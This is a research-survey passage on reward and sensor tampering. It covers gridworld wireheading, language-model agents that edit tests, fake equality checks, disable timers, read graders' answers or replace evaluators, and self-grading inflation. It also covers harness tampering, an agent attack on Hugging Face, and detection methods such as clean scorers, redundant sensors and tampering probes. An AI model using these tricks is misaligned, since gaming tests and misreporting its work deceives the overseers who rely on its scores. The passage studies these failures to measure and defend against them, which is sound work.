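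*Satisfied, Not Solving* offers a further hypothesis for that. Even random pressing keeps the needs low and collects most of the 0.75, so the agent can gain little more except by timing its presses better. These small, frequent rewards may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal, especially when the algorithm normalises its updates. The logs fit this account but do not test it. All but one of the 80 seeds reached the goal at some point, but of the 77 that later failed, only seven had partly learned to reach it first. In most seeds, therefore, there was no learned skill for tampering to displace.

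The same algorithm also failed without the reset when the needs grew faster. Some DoorKey agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the need for grasping. This is gaming the measure rather than tampering with the sensor, since the agent really does pick up the key each time. The strategy was bad even by the agents' own reward. The other two needs stayed high, and the agents' average internal return in the recorded episodes was negative.

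#### Putting a price on the button

Deducting 0.1 from the reward for each button press restored performance on the task in all 20 seeds. The author had predicted recovery in only about three. The agents learned more slowly than those without a button, and in seven seeds they still pressed it at least once an episode.

The size of the penalty matters because an untrained agent presses so often. In a long episode, an agent that chooses at random makes a discounted total of about 14 presses. A penalty of 0.01 per press reduces its reward by 0.14, well below the 0.75 it can collect from relief. A penalty of 0.1 reduces it by about 1.4, so random pressing becomes a clear loss. This may help explain the jump from three solved seeds to 20, though no experiment tested penalties in between.

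As with the rug penalty, the designers had to know about the exploit and detect it without error, which is easy when tampering is a single labelled action. The experiments used only one configuration of PPO, apart from the normalisation and one test of discounting, so it is unknown whether different exploration settings would have prevented the collapse. This gap is important because the failed agents behaved almost randomly.

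### Rewards found by search

The needs in these experiments were designed by hand, so a better choice of needs might have resisted tampering. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested this with a computer search. Each candidate reward had four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or box. The search varied how much each need mattered, how fast it grew and how much each event relieved it. It scored 240 candidates by how well PPO learned two tasks with each, including DoorKey.

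The reset action was not available during the search. Metoyer then used a selected reward to train new agents on DoorKey, with and without the reset. All 20 seeds solved the task without the reset, but only four of 20 did with it. Average success over all of training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. PPO without any internal reward had averaged 0.286 on other seeds, so the selected reward was again worse than none when the reset was available.

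The selected reward has a cap for the same reason as the hand-designed one, except that each need has its own weight. The four weights are 0.554, 0.632, 0.966 and 0.406, so the drive at the start is

$$0.5^2 \times (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) \approx 0.64$$

Before the test, Metoyer used this number to predict, in the public protocol, that learning would collapse. The number was positive, which meant that pressing the button at the start would benefit the agent.

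The evidence for the collapse is much stronger than the evidence that the agents tampered deliberately. In the last tenth of training they pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for random choice. The study counted behaviour as resembling wireheading if the agents' average success was clearly below that of agents without an internal reward and they pressed the button more than once per episode. The agents met both conditions, but Metoyer points out that a random policy would easily meet the second in a long, failed episode. Agents in the control group pressed the button on only 0.004% of steps, but they had learned the task and had little reason to take an action that did nothing.

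The search could not select rewards that resist the reset because no candidate had been tested against it. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for such a search. This approach has the same limitation as the penalties, since designers can include only exploits they have thought of.

### What small worlds can show

In a small world, researchers can add one way to tamper and keep everything else the same. Accounts of tampering in ordinary research rarely allow such a controlled comparison. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, including an agent in a video game that sought out drug-induced hallucinations to appear successful. Most of the researchers involved were not looking for such behaviour, so their accounts are better evidence that exploits arise without anyone planning them than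 results from a specially built grid. However, they do not show how often the same training would have produced an honest agent.

Leike and colleagues suggest using small worlds as a minimum safety check, because an algorithm that misbehaves in a simple grid is unlikely to be safe in a complex one. Passing the check is much weaker evidence of safety, since an agent might leave the bucket alone either because it has a sound goal or because it never discovered what the bucket does.

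These grids also make it unusually easy for an agent to discover how to tamper. One that chooses randomly among seven actions has about a 95% chance of pressing a reset button within 20 steps. If tampering required one exact sequence of ten actions, random choices would produce it about once in 280 million tries. Covering a real camera may be closer to the ten-action case for an agent that learns only by trial and error. The simulated running robots are a partial counterexample, because they learned to trigger faults that random movement seldom reached. Their skill at the assigned task may have led them to those faults.

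The grid experiments also do not settle the dispute about what trained agents pursue. All the learning agents could use the exploit while reward was still shaping their policies. Osei's robot could have learned to cover dirt simply because doing so had earned points on those squares, without having a goal about the sensor's count. The earlier test, which offers a trained robot new shortcuts, could show whether it had such a goal.

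## Language-model agents that tamper with tests and scorers

A robot may need many physical actions to cover a camera, but an agent that writes software can often reach its sensor with a single command. Such an agent consists of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Its designers usually judge its work by running tests, which are often among the files the agent can open.

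### Tests, timers and scoring scripts

Suppose an agent has to write a program $p$ that sorts lists of numbers. The designers want it to sort every possible list, but they can check only a few, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, whose correct results $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ they have written down. A unit test runs the program on one of these lists and compares the output with the expected result:

$$o_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(x_i) = y_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

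A scoring script turns the results into a number, such as the share of tests passed:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i$$

The program's behavior on every possible list corresponds to the state of the office, the test results to the camera's picture, and the scoring script to the reward function. A timer is a sensor for speed. It reads the clock before and after the program runs, and the difference is the true running time only if the program has really finished by the second reading.

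The comparison with a camera is limited because a robot has to handle a camera physically and usually cannot look up how the software scores a picture. A software agent can read the test file and learn exactly which inputs to expect. If it has permission to write to the file, it can change an expected result with the same command it uses for its ordinary work. The sensor and the reward function may also be a few lines apart in one file, so tampering with the input differs less in practice from tampering with the rule.

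Software also makes one defence much easier. Designers can keep a clean copy of the tests and run it after the agent has finished. They can't do the same for a physical measurement, because they can't go back and photograph a floor as it was last week.

### Editing the scorer, exploiting a weak test and reading answers

An agent with a broken sorting program could edit the tests so that they always pass. This is tampering in the strict sense, because the results no longer depend on what the program does. The agent could instead write a program that recognises the test lists and returns a stored answer for each. The tests would still measure the program's output correctly, but the designers chose too few lists to show whether the program can sort.

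The agent might also find somebody else's finished program on the disk and submit it. That program does sort lists, so its passing result is correct, but the result doesn't show that the agent can write such a program itself.

| What the agent does | What is misleading | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the scorer | The test result | Scoring with a clean copy |
| Exploits a weak test | The assumption that passing means the program works | More tests, or hidden ones |
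| Reads the answer | The assumption that the agent solved the problem | Removing the answer from the agent's reach |

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) studied the first two behaviours by giving agents programming tasks they could not pass honestly. They changed the tests in existing collections of tasks to contradict the written instructions. Agents could read and edit the tests but were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass counted as cheating. On tasks from large software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected result was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short, single-file problems with one wrong result, it passed only 2.9% of the time.

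The models cheated in different ways. On the large projects with contradictory tests, Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 also used stored answers, functions that counted how often the test had called them, and objects that compared as equal to anything.

An object of that last kind leaves the test file unchanged, but the comparison inside the test no longer checks anything. The coffee-spill question from Everitt and colleagues helps classify it. If somebody broke the program on purpose, the test would still pass, so this is tampering even though the agent obeyed the order not to edit the tests. A program that stores the expected answers is different, because the test would fail if somebody changed a stored answer.

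When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer cheat by editing them, but other ways of cheating still worked. Read-only tests helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

These rates come from tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, so they don't show how often it would cheat on an ordinary task. They also depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest prompt, which told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, even though this was impossible. The rate was 1% under the strictest prompt, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

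### From rare tampering to routine cheating

In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether a language model that learns minor forms of dishonesty will go on to tamper with its reward. They trained the model on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour. It could earn reward at first by echoing a user's political views, and later by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward.

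The model edited the reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those, it also changed a test that might have revealed the edit. A model without this sequence of training never edited the code in 100,000 trials. The behavior had therefore spread from flattery and false checklists to tampering with the reward function, but only rarely, and after training that the researchers had designed to encourage it.

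Within a year, similar behaviour was appearing in ordinary evaluations. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 cheated when asked to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The submitted code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish. Of these two tricks, only disabling the command tampered with a sensor. On another task, o3 replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success.

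METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on a broad collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one of those tasks, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests the difference may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks. But those tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different agent software.

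Ignorance of what the user wanted does not explain all of these cases. After o3 planned its approach to the graphics processor task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations, and concludes that o3 learned to cheat during training. This conclusion leaves open whether o3 values reward itself.

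METR later published a collection of agent runs that includes 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking. METR found many of these cases by looking for unusual scores and suspicious words, so it warns against using their share of the collection to estimate how often models cheat.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on tasks that had both honest solutions and shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly after its initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but then learned mainly from example answers, used exploits in 0.6% of runs. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages cheating, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Each model attempted only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains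 of linked tasks, so a model with a measured rate of 0% could have a true rate of a few percent.

Thaman's overall rates combine tampering with five other kinds of exploit. In one example, o3 had to extract certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which would have taken about eight steps. Instead, it found a file containing the grader's precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. This was not tampering, because the answers were correct and o3 did not alter the grader. Simple changes, such as removing access to that file, reduced the exploit rate by 87.7%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed just as many tasks.

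### Models that grade their own work

In some training methods, a language model evaluates its own answers. If its grade also sets its reward, the model does not have to find a file or defeat a timer, because it produces the reading itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests this case. The model writes an answer $y$ and then a grade $g$ between 0 and 1, and its reward is

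$$\tilde{R}(y, g) = g.$$

A grade of 1 gives the highest possible reward whatever the answer is. This meets the condition in the paper's theorem, described earlier, under which tampering is always available and always scores higher than honest work.

The experiments used two models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks were to decide whether a film review was positive, to do single-digit arithmetic, and to summarise a news article in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the control condition, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of using the grade as the reward.

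The paper defines grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade determined the reward and about 0.55 when it did not. Llama's rewards rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Rewarding the grade therefore made inflation much worse, but the models also graded themselves well above their measured accuracy when the grade did not affect their reward.

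Part of that remaining gap may come from the accuracy measure. The researchers scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words can get a low ROUGE score, so a model that grades it highly is not necessarily overconfident. This problem affects both conditions, so it does not explain the difference between them.

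Inflation was lower on film reviews, at about 0.20. The researchers suggest that ambiguous tasks such as summarising make inflated grades more attractive. There is also a simpler possibility. A grade cannot exceed 1, so

$$\text{inflation} \leq 1 - \text{accuracy}.$$

A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly cannot have an inflation above 0.20, even if it always gives itself full marks. On summaries, an accuracy of 0.05 allows inflation of up to 0.95. The difference in inflation between tasks may therefore reflect the models' accuracy rather than their tendency to inflate their scores.

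Inflating the grade did not always ruin the work. Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic problems right while overstating its grades. Its reward penalised neither wrong nor correct answers, so training did not push it to lose a skill it already had.

### A reported score and a trusted score

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) compares the score an agent reports with one computed by reference code. The agent receives a folder of code that trains and evaluates a machine learning model, and has to raise the evaluation score. It may edit any file in the folder. In the protected versions of the experiment, the reference code is a clean copy of the evaluation code, kept outside the folder and run on the same trained model. In the unprotected versions, the reference code is inside the folder, so the agent could in principle edit it too.

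The difference between the two scores reveals a changed evaluator, but not every kind of cheating. If the agent trains its model on the test answers, the clean code, which uses the same test data, will also give the model a high score. Atinafu and Cohen therefore also logged which files the training code opened.

The first experiment used scripted attacks that both edited the evaluator and read the test data. With no protection, both methods worked in all 120 runs for each language model. Using the clean evaluator stopped only the evaluator edits, and blocking access to test data during training stopped only the reading of test data. The two defences together stopped both methods.

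They then ran agents with instructions to improve the score but none to cheat. These agents used either the small language model TinyLlama or a larger model from the Qwen family. They edited the evaluation code in 50% of runs and never read the test data during training. With the clean evaluator in place, none of the edits affected the score, but the typical run took 25% to 31% longer.

The 50% figure combines equal numbers of runs from two agent designs, so it would also result if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. Both language models were much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, and a weak model may change an evaluation file without any plan to inflate its score. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the defences than about how often capable agents tamper.

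A difference between the reported and trusted scores does not prove tampering, either. Atinafu and Cohen also ran an agent that edited nothing, and its two scores differed in 7 of 120 unprotected runs with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. They labelled these runs inconclusive because they found no interference in the files or access logs.

### Agents that rewrite their own software

A language model's harness is the software that manages its prompts, tools and memory. A self-improving agent repeatedly edits its own harness, runs the new version on a set of tasks and keeps the versions that score well. If the harness includes code that measures or records the score, the agent can appear to improve by changing that code.

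In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to look for such changes in published records from five systems. Four were self-improving systems, and the fifth was ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace but not its own harness. They give an example in which two lines, hidden among many useful edits, replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before saving it. The table shows the share of rounds in which the model reported at least one problem, and the average number of problems it reported per round.

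| System | Rounds with a reported problem | Problems per round |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

These are a model's judgements, and people checked only a sample of them. In a separate test with planted edits, Luna located 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. That error rate applies to single edits, but a round can contain many. If a round had ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be

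$$1 - (1 - 0.063)^{10} \approx 0.48.$$

The true rate of false alarms may be lower, because Wang and colleagues designed each harmless edit to resemble a tampering edit in the same place. Even so, the figures in the table do not directly measure how often the systems tampered.

Wang and colleagues also use a much broader definition than sensor tampering. It covers failures to follow required procedures, respect access limits or record where a result came from, even if the agent didn't intend to cheat and its score didn't rise, so an ordinary programming mistake can qualify. In HyperAgents, 59% of the reported problems were in the evaluation process, where sensor tampering would occur. In ADAS, the largest share, 42%, involved how the agent ran its tasks.

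The study also shows how long bad edits last, which single-task tests cannot. Each new version inherits code from an earlier one. In HyperAgents and DGM, some problems from the first ten rounds were still present after 80 to 100 rounds, and the final best agents had an average of 5.2 and 3.5 reported problems, respectively. An edit that inflates a version's score could help that version survive, but the records do not show that this is why these edits lasted.

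### Searching for answers and measuring ability

Agents that cannot edit anything may still look for answers. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard problems from three large software projects. The models could read files but not change them, and they had no network access. Gui had also removed later versions of the code that might contain the solution. Nearly every model searched for the solution anyway, first in the project's history and sometimes across the whole disk. Such searches were rare on easier problems.

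Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. The searches fit that explanation, but the experiment did not examine how the models were trained. Some behaviour that Gui classifies as most serious, such as listing installed libraries, can also be part of normal programming. The models could not change any files, so none of this behaviour was tampering with a scorer.

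In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Cheating also makes it harder for people to measure what a model can do. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated those runs:

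| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The way cheating runs are counted can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts a very long task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly four times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 33% if the cheating runs are left out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the 60% figure would place the task within the model's time horizon.

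METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do, and leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It relied partly on other test results to judge that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems.

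In METR's published examples, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It did not change the scorer in either example, so a clean copy of the scoring code would have given the same results and would not have helped METR decide which time horizon to believe.

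## Extra sensors and the detection of false readings

To check a sensor reading, designers need other evidence about the same moment, because they cannot rerun a physical measurement later as they can a software test. The most obvious way to get that evidence is to install a second sensor.

### When a second sensor helps

Suppose two cameras watch the office from opposite corners, and the program counts the floor as clean only if it looks clean in both pictures. The robot has a 10% chance of being able to fool each camera. If these chances are independent, it can fool both with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But if both cameras store their pictures on one recorder, and the robot has a 5% chance of gaining access to it, the probability rises to

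$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \approx 0.06.$$

More cameras on the same recorder cannot bring this below 5%, because a robot that can overwrite one camera's file can overwrite the others too. Cameras that share no equipment can still share a weakness. Switching off the lights darkens every view, and a sheet over a spill hides it from the cameras in both corners.

A different kind of sensor shares fewer weaknesses with a camera than a second camera would. A scale under the bin would show that no dirt had arrived even if a cloth covered the lens, though the robot could fool the scale by throwing in clean paper. Faking each extra sensor takes a robot time, which can make tampering score lower than cleaning, but a software agent may be able to overwrite ten files almost as quickly as one.

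A second sensor can also expose tampering that only partly succeeds. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, give the example of an AI system that hacks only one of two cameras watching a diamond, so the footage from the two cameras conflicts. If the system had honestly tried to protect the diamond and failed, both cameras would probably show an empty vault. Roger and colleagues warn that some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail.

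When sensors conflict, designers still have to work out which one is wrong. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) separates the true value of a quantity, $X^*$, from the reading, $X$. A real change in $X^*$ can also affect whatever depends on it, while a false reading changes only $X$. For example, dust from a dirty floor collects in an air filter. If a camera suddenly shows a clean floor but the filter keeps collecting as much dust as before, the picture is probably false.

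This reasoning assumes that the reading itself has no effects. The assumption fails for a robot that steers by the camera, because a false picture changes where the robot goes. The designers also need a filter that the robot has not tampered with.

### The corrupt-reward model

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out what an agent can learn when its rewards may be false. In their model, each state $s$ has an intended reward $R^*(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the agent observes

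$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(R^*(s)).$$

For each state $s$, the function $C_s$ describes how that state corrupts the reward. Where nothing is wrong, $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so $C_s$ turns every reward there into 1.

Their first result is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, which means that no agent can do well without some assumption about the corruption. Suppose any intended reward and any corruption are possible. Every world then has a mirror image, in which the intended reward is $1 - R^*(s)$ and the corruption function is $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$. The observed reward is the same in both:

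$$C^-_s(1 - R^*(s)) = C_s(R^*(s)) = \hat{R}(s)$$

The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If its total intended reward over $t$ steps is $G$ in the first world, it is $t - G$ in the mirror image. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could get in the first world. The highest total in the mirror image is then $t - m$, and the agent falls short of the best policy by

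$$M - G \quad \text{in the first world and} \quad (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m \quad \text{in its mirror image.}$$

The two shortfalls add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M - m)/2$ or more. Since $M - m$ is the shortfall of the worst possible policy, any agent's worst case is at least half as bad as that policy's. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one.

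Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states, letting the agent move freely and stay where it liked, and making high rewards common. In some environments, an agent can still do almost as badly as possible. With $n$ risky states, its average loss per step can approach $1 - 1/n$, or 0.9 if there are ten. This holds even for an agent that tries to maximise the intended reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence.

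Two corrupt states are enough to make the worst state look best and the best state look worst. The agent never discovers the error because it learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, where the same corruption is always present.

Evidence from elsewhere can show whether a sensor reading is false. Suppose a house has a kitchen and a bathroom, each with an intended reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of the rooms corrupts what the robot observes while it is there. The robot observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the bathroom.

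| Where the robot learns each room's reward | Possible intended rewards (kitchen, bathroom) |
|---|---|
| Only in that room | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| In both rooms | (0, 1) |

In the first case, either reward could be false. In the second, the robot receives the same pair of rewards in both rooms. If the pair were wrong, both rooms would have to be corrupt, and the robot knows that at most one is.

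Everitt and colleagues generalise this to any finite number of states. When at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn every intended reward if it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With $2q + 1$ observations, at most $q$ are false, so the majority is right. They call this decoupled feedback, and it can also serve as a training method.

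The proof guarantees that learning takes a finite time on average, but the bound is very loose. For ten states, four actions and an average of at most three steps between any two states, the bound is about 49 million steps.

The theorem also depends on knowing $q$. Five cameras give a correct majority if the robot can fool at most two of them. But if all five use a recorder that the robot can access, $q$ is five and the majority is no longer guaranteed to be correct. When every source is false in the same way, the agent is again in the situation that the no-free-lunch theorem describes.

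### Random tests of nuclear instruments

Nuclear inspectors also have to guard against sensor tampering, in their case by people. They measure radiation to check whether a country is keeping to a treaty, but the country may have had access to their detectors and may want to hide a violation. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) tests a method that changes a detector's settings at random to reveal tampering.

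The example attack is hidden code that runs only on Sundays and records some gamma rays twice. The extra counts could help conceal the removal of radioactive material. The code replaces a standard copying function while the software is running, so inspectors who read the source files would not find it.

To test a detector, Li and colleagues took 100 measurements of a known caesium source, each lasting 30 seconds. For each one they chose the amplification, the pulse width and the clock time at random, with the clock set to some moment in the past week. Each measurement is a spectrum, which gives the number of gamma rays at each energy. The 100 spectra form the detector's signature. Inspectors later repeat the same sequence of settings and compare each new spectrum $y$ with the corresponding old one $x$:

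$$\frac{\chi^2}{\nu} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{(x_j - y_j)^2}{x_j + y_j}$$

where $J$ is the number of energy ranges. A larger value means a worse match.

Changing the clock makes the hidden code run during the test, because about 14 of 100 random times will fall on a Sunday. If the code ran for only one hour a week, the same test would have about a 45% chance of catching it running. If it depended on something the inspectors never varied, they might never see it run.

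The original version of the method, from 2025, compared a detector only with its own earlier signature. Inspectors could not record the detector's behaviour at new settings once it had left their control, so Li and colleagues compared it with a "golden copy", another detector kept in a secure laboratory.

Two detectors can give different readings even without an attack, which makes the comparison harder. This normal mismatch was often between 3 and 15, and it changed with the pulse width. The attacked measurements were clearly above this changing baseline, even when the two detectors came from different manufacturers. But people identified them by eye on a graph, and the researchers did not build an automatic alarm. Different surroundings could also cause false alarms.

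Designers could similarly test a robot's camera by flashing a lamp at random moments. A frozen frame or a replay would not show the flashes. A photograph in front of the lens would be harder to detect because the lamp might light it up too. An agent that could predict the flashes might also add them to a fake video. The method requires a trusted record of how the sensor should respond, and random choices that the tamperer does not learn in advance.

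### The guarded diamond

In some cases, every sensor may give the reading it would give if the agent had really met the goal. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes such a case, in which a diamond is kept in a guarded vault and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show after a given series of actions. One series lets a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of each camera. The model correctly predicts that every image will show a diamond.

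The model may have had to keep track of the theft to make that prediction. If so, it could have "latent knowledge" that the diamond is gone, meaning that its internal calculation represents this fact even though the predicted images don't show it.

Designers would like to train a *reporter*, a program that reads the model's internal state and answers "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it on answers from people who look at the images. This training could produce a reporter that outputs whether the model represents the diamond as present, or one that predicts what a person would conclude from the images.

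| What happens | Person's answer | Reporter of what the model knows | Reporter of what a person would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the images show it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and the images show an empty vault | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the images still show it | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training examples include only the first two cases, both reporters answer every question correctly, so the data don't favour either one, just as they didn't favour either the box or the camera hypothesis. Adding the third case makes things worse, because the person's answer is wrong and training penalises the reporter that contradicts it. People could open the vault and correct the person's answer, but some cases will be too hard for them to check.

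Asking a language model directly may run into the same difficulty. Roger and colleagues expect that in hard cases the model will answer based on whether "humans think there is a diamond", because its training text contains no answers that required more than human understanding. They concede that asking would work on at least some of their simpler examples.

### A benchmark from 2023

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four text datasets to study this problem experimentally. Each example describes a situation and includes several yes-or-no measurements and the true answer to a question about the outcome. The techniques had to work without the true answers for difficult examples. The researchers used those answers to score the techniques and choose which ones to present.

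| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the vault at the end of a short program? | Greatest shine, greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include "Diamond" | Programs made only from simple actions |
| Generated stories | Does an AI system in a story meet its profit target? | What an auditor finds on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records | Stories in simple English without interference |
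| Text properties | Does a passage meet a given condition? | Whether an edited version has positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | Passages with edits that cannot imitate the condition's effects |
| Function correctness | Does a program do what its description says? | The results of 5 to 10 tests | Correct or completely failing programs of up to four lines |

In the *trusted* examples, the measurements always match the true answer. They represent situations that people understand well enough to rule out tampering. The *untrusted* examples are more varied, and some have misleading measurements. An example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the outcome happened and a *fake positive* if it did not.

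In one fake positive from the diamond dataset, the measurements fail separately. A robber removes the diamond from the vault, but a rock that is just as hard remains, so the hardness measurement stays positive. Other code has already replaced the functions that report the shine and print the contents. In a typical fake positive from the stories, an AI system makes no money but plans a fake bank website and false transaction records.

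The other two datasets are further from sensor tampering. In one example, a program should add two numbers but doubles the first. It passes because the tests cover only 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. These tests are too limited, but nobody has interfered with them. The story dataset has a different weakness, because another language model, GPT-4, supplied both the measurements and the "true" answers.

#### Seven ways to find the fakes

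Each technique scores every positive example. The benchmark measures how often a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

Most of the techniques start with a language model trained to predict the measurements on all the examples. They then add a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. The table lists each technique's training and the conditions it needs to work.

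| Technique | Training | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted fine-tuning | The whole model learns the outcome from trusted examples | What it learns on easy examples carries over to hard ones |
| Measurement prediction | The whole model learns to predict the measurements on all examples | It is less confident about fakes |
| Trusted probe | A probe on the prediction model learns from trusted examples | The probe picks out the outcome and not just the predicted measurements |
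| Probing for evidence of tampering | A probe separates trusted examples from untrusted ones with conflicting measurements | Complete tampering looks like partial tampering inside the model |
| Dirtiness probing | A probe separates trusted positives from untrusted positives | Fakes differ more from trusted positives than new real successes do |
| Probing after concept erasure | A probe learns from trusted examples after the erasure of information about the combined measurement | The remaining information still reveals the outcome |
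| Exclusion fine-tuning | The model learns the combined result from everything except untrusted positives | It calculates the outcome once and uses it to predict all the measurements |

The erasure is a short calculation. Let $z$ be the model's internal numbers for one example, and let $u$ be the direction, scaled to length 1, from the average untrusted example with any negative measurement to the average one with all measurements positive. The probe receives

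$$z' = z - (z \cdot u)\,u.$$

After this step, the two averages are equal, so a weighted sum can no longer use the difference between them. This is meant to make the probe use the model's representation of the diamond instead. But if the model represents the diamond and the measurements in the same direction, the erasure removes both.

A model may predict a positive measurement either because the diamond is there or because of a trick specific to that measurement. Exclusion fine-tuning continues to train the model to predict the individual measurements on untrusted positives, but does not train it on those examples to predict that all the measurements are positive. The combined prediction may therefore come to depend on the diamond but not on the tricks.

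#### The scores

On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and dirtiness probing 0.91, both with a small model of 350 million parameters. Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89. Probing after concept erasure also did better than the two simple baselines, trusted fine-tuning and measurement prediction. Roger and colleagues describe these results inconsistently. When discussing the diamond experiment, they say that no technique comes close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in their summary they say that four do.

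They also doubt their own explanation of why exclusion fine-tuning beats the baselines. A simplified version, without continued training on individual measurements of untrusted positives, scored 0.90, so the gain may have another cause.

None of the techniques worked well on all four datasets. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best, but it did much worse than a probe trained on the true answers, which was almost perfect. Some probes trained on trusted stories did worse than guessing, so they tended to rank the fakes above the real successes. On text properties, the dirtiness probe beat the baselines and the evidence probe beat them notably, but the evidence probe was not close to a probe trained on the true answers. On function correctness, nothing beat the baselines.

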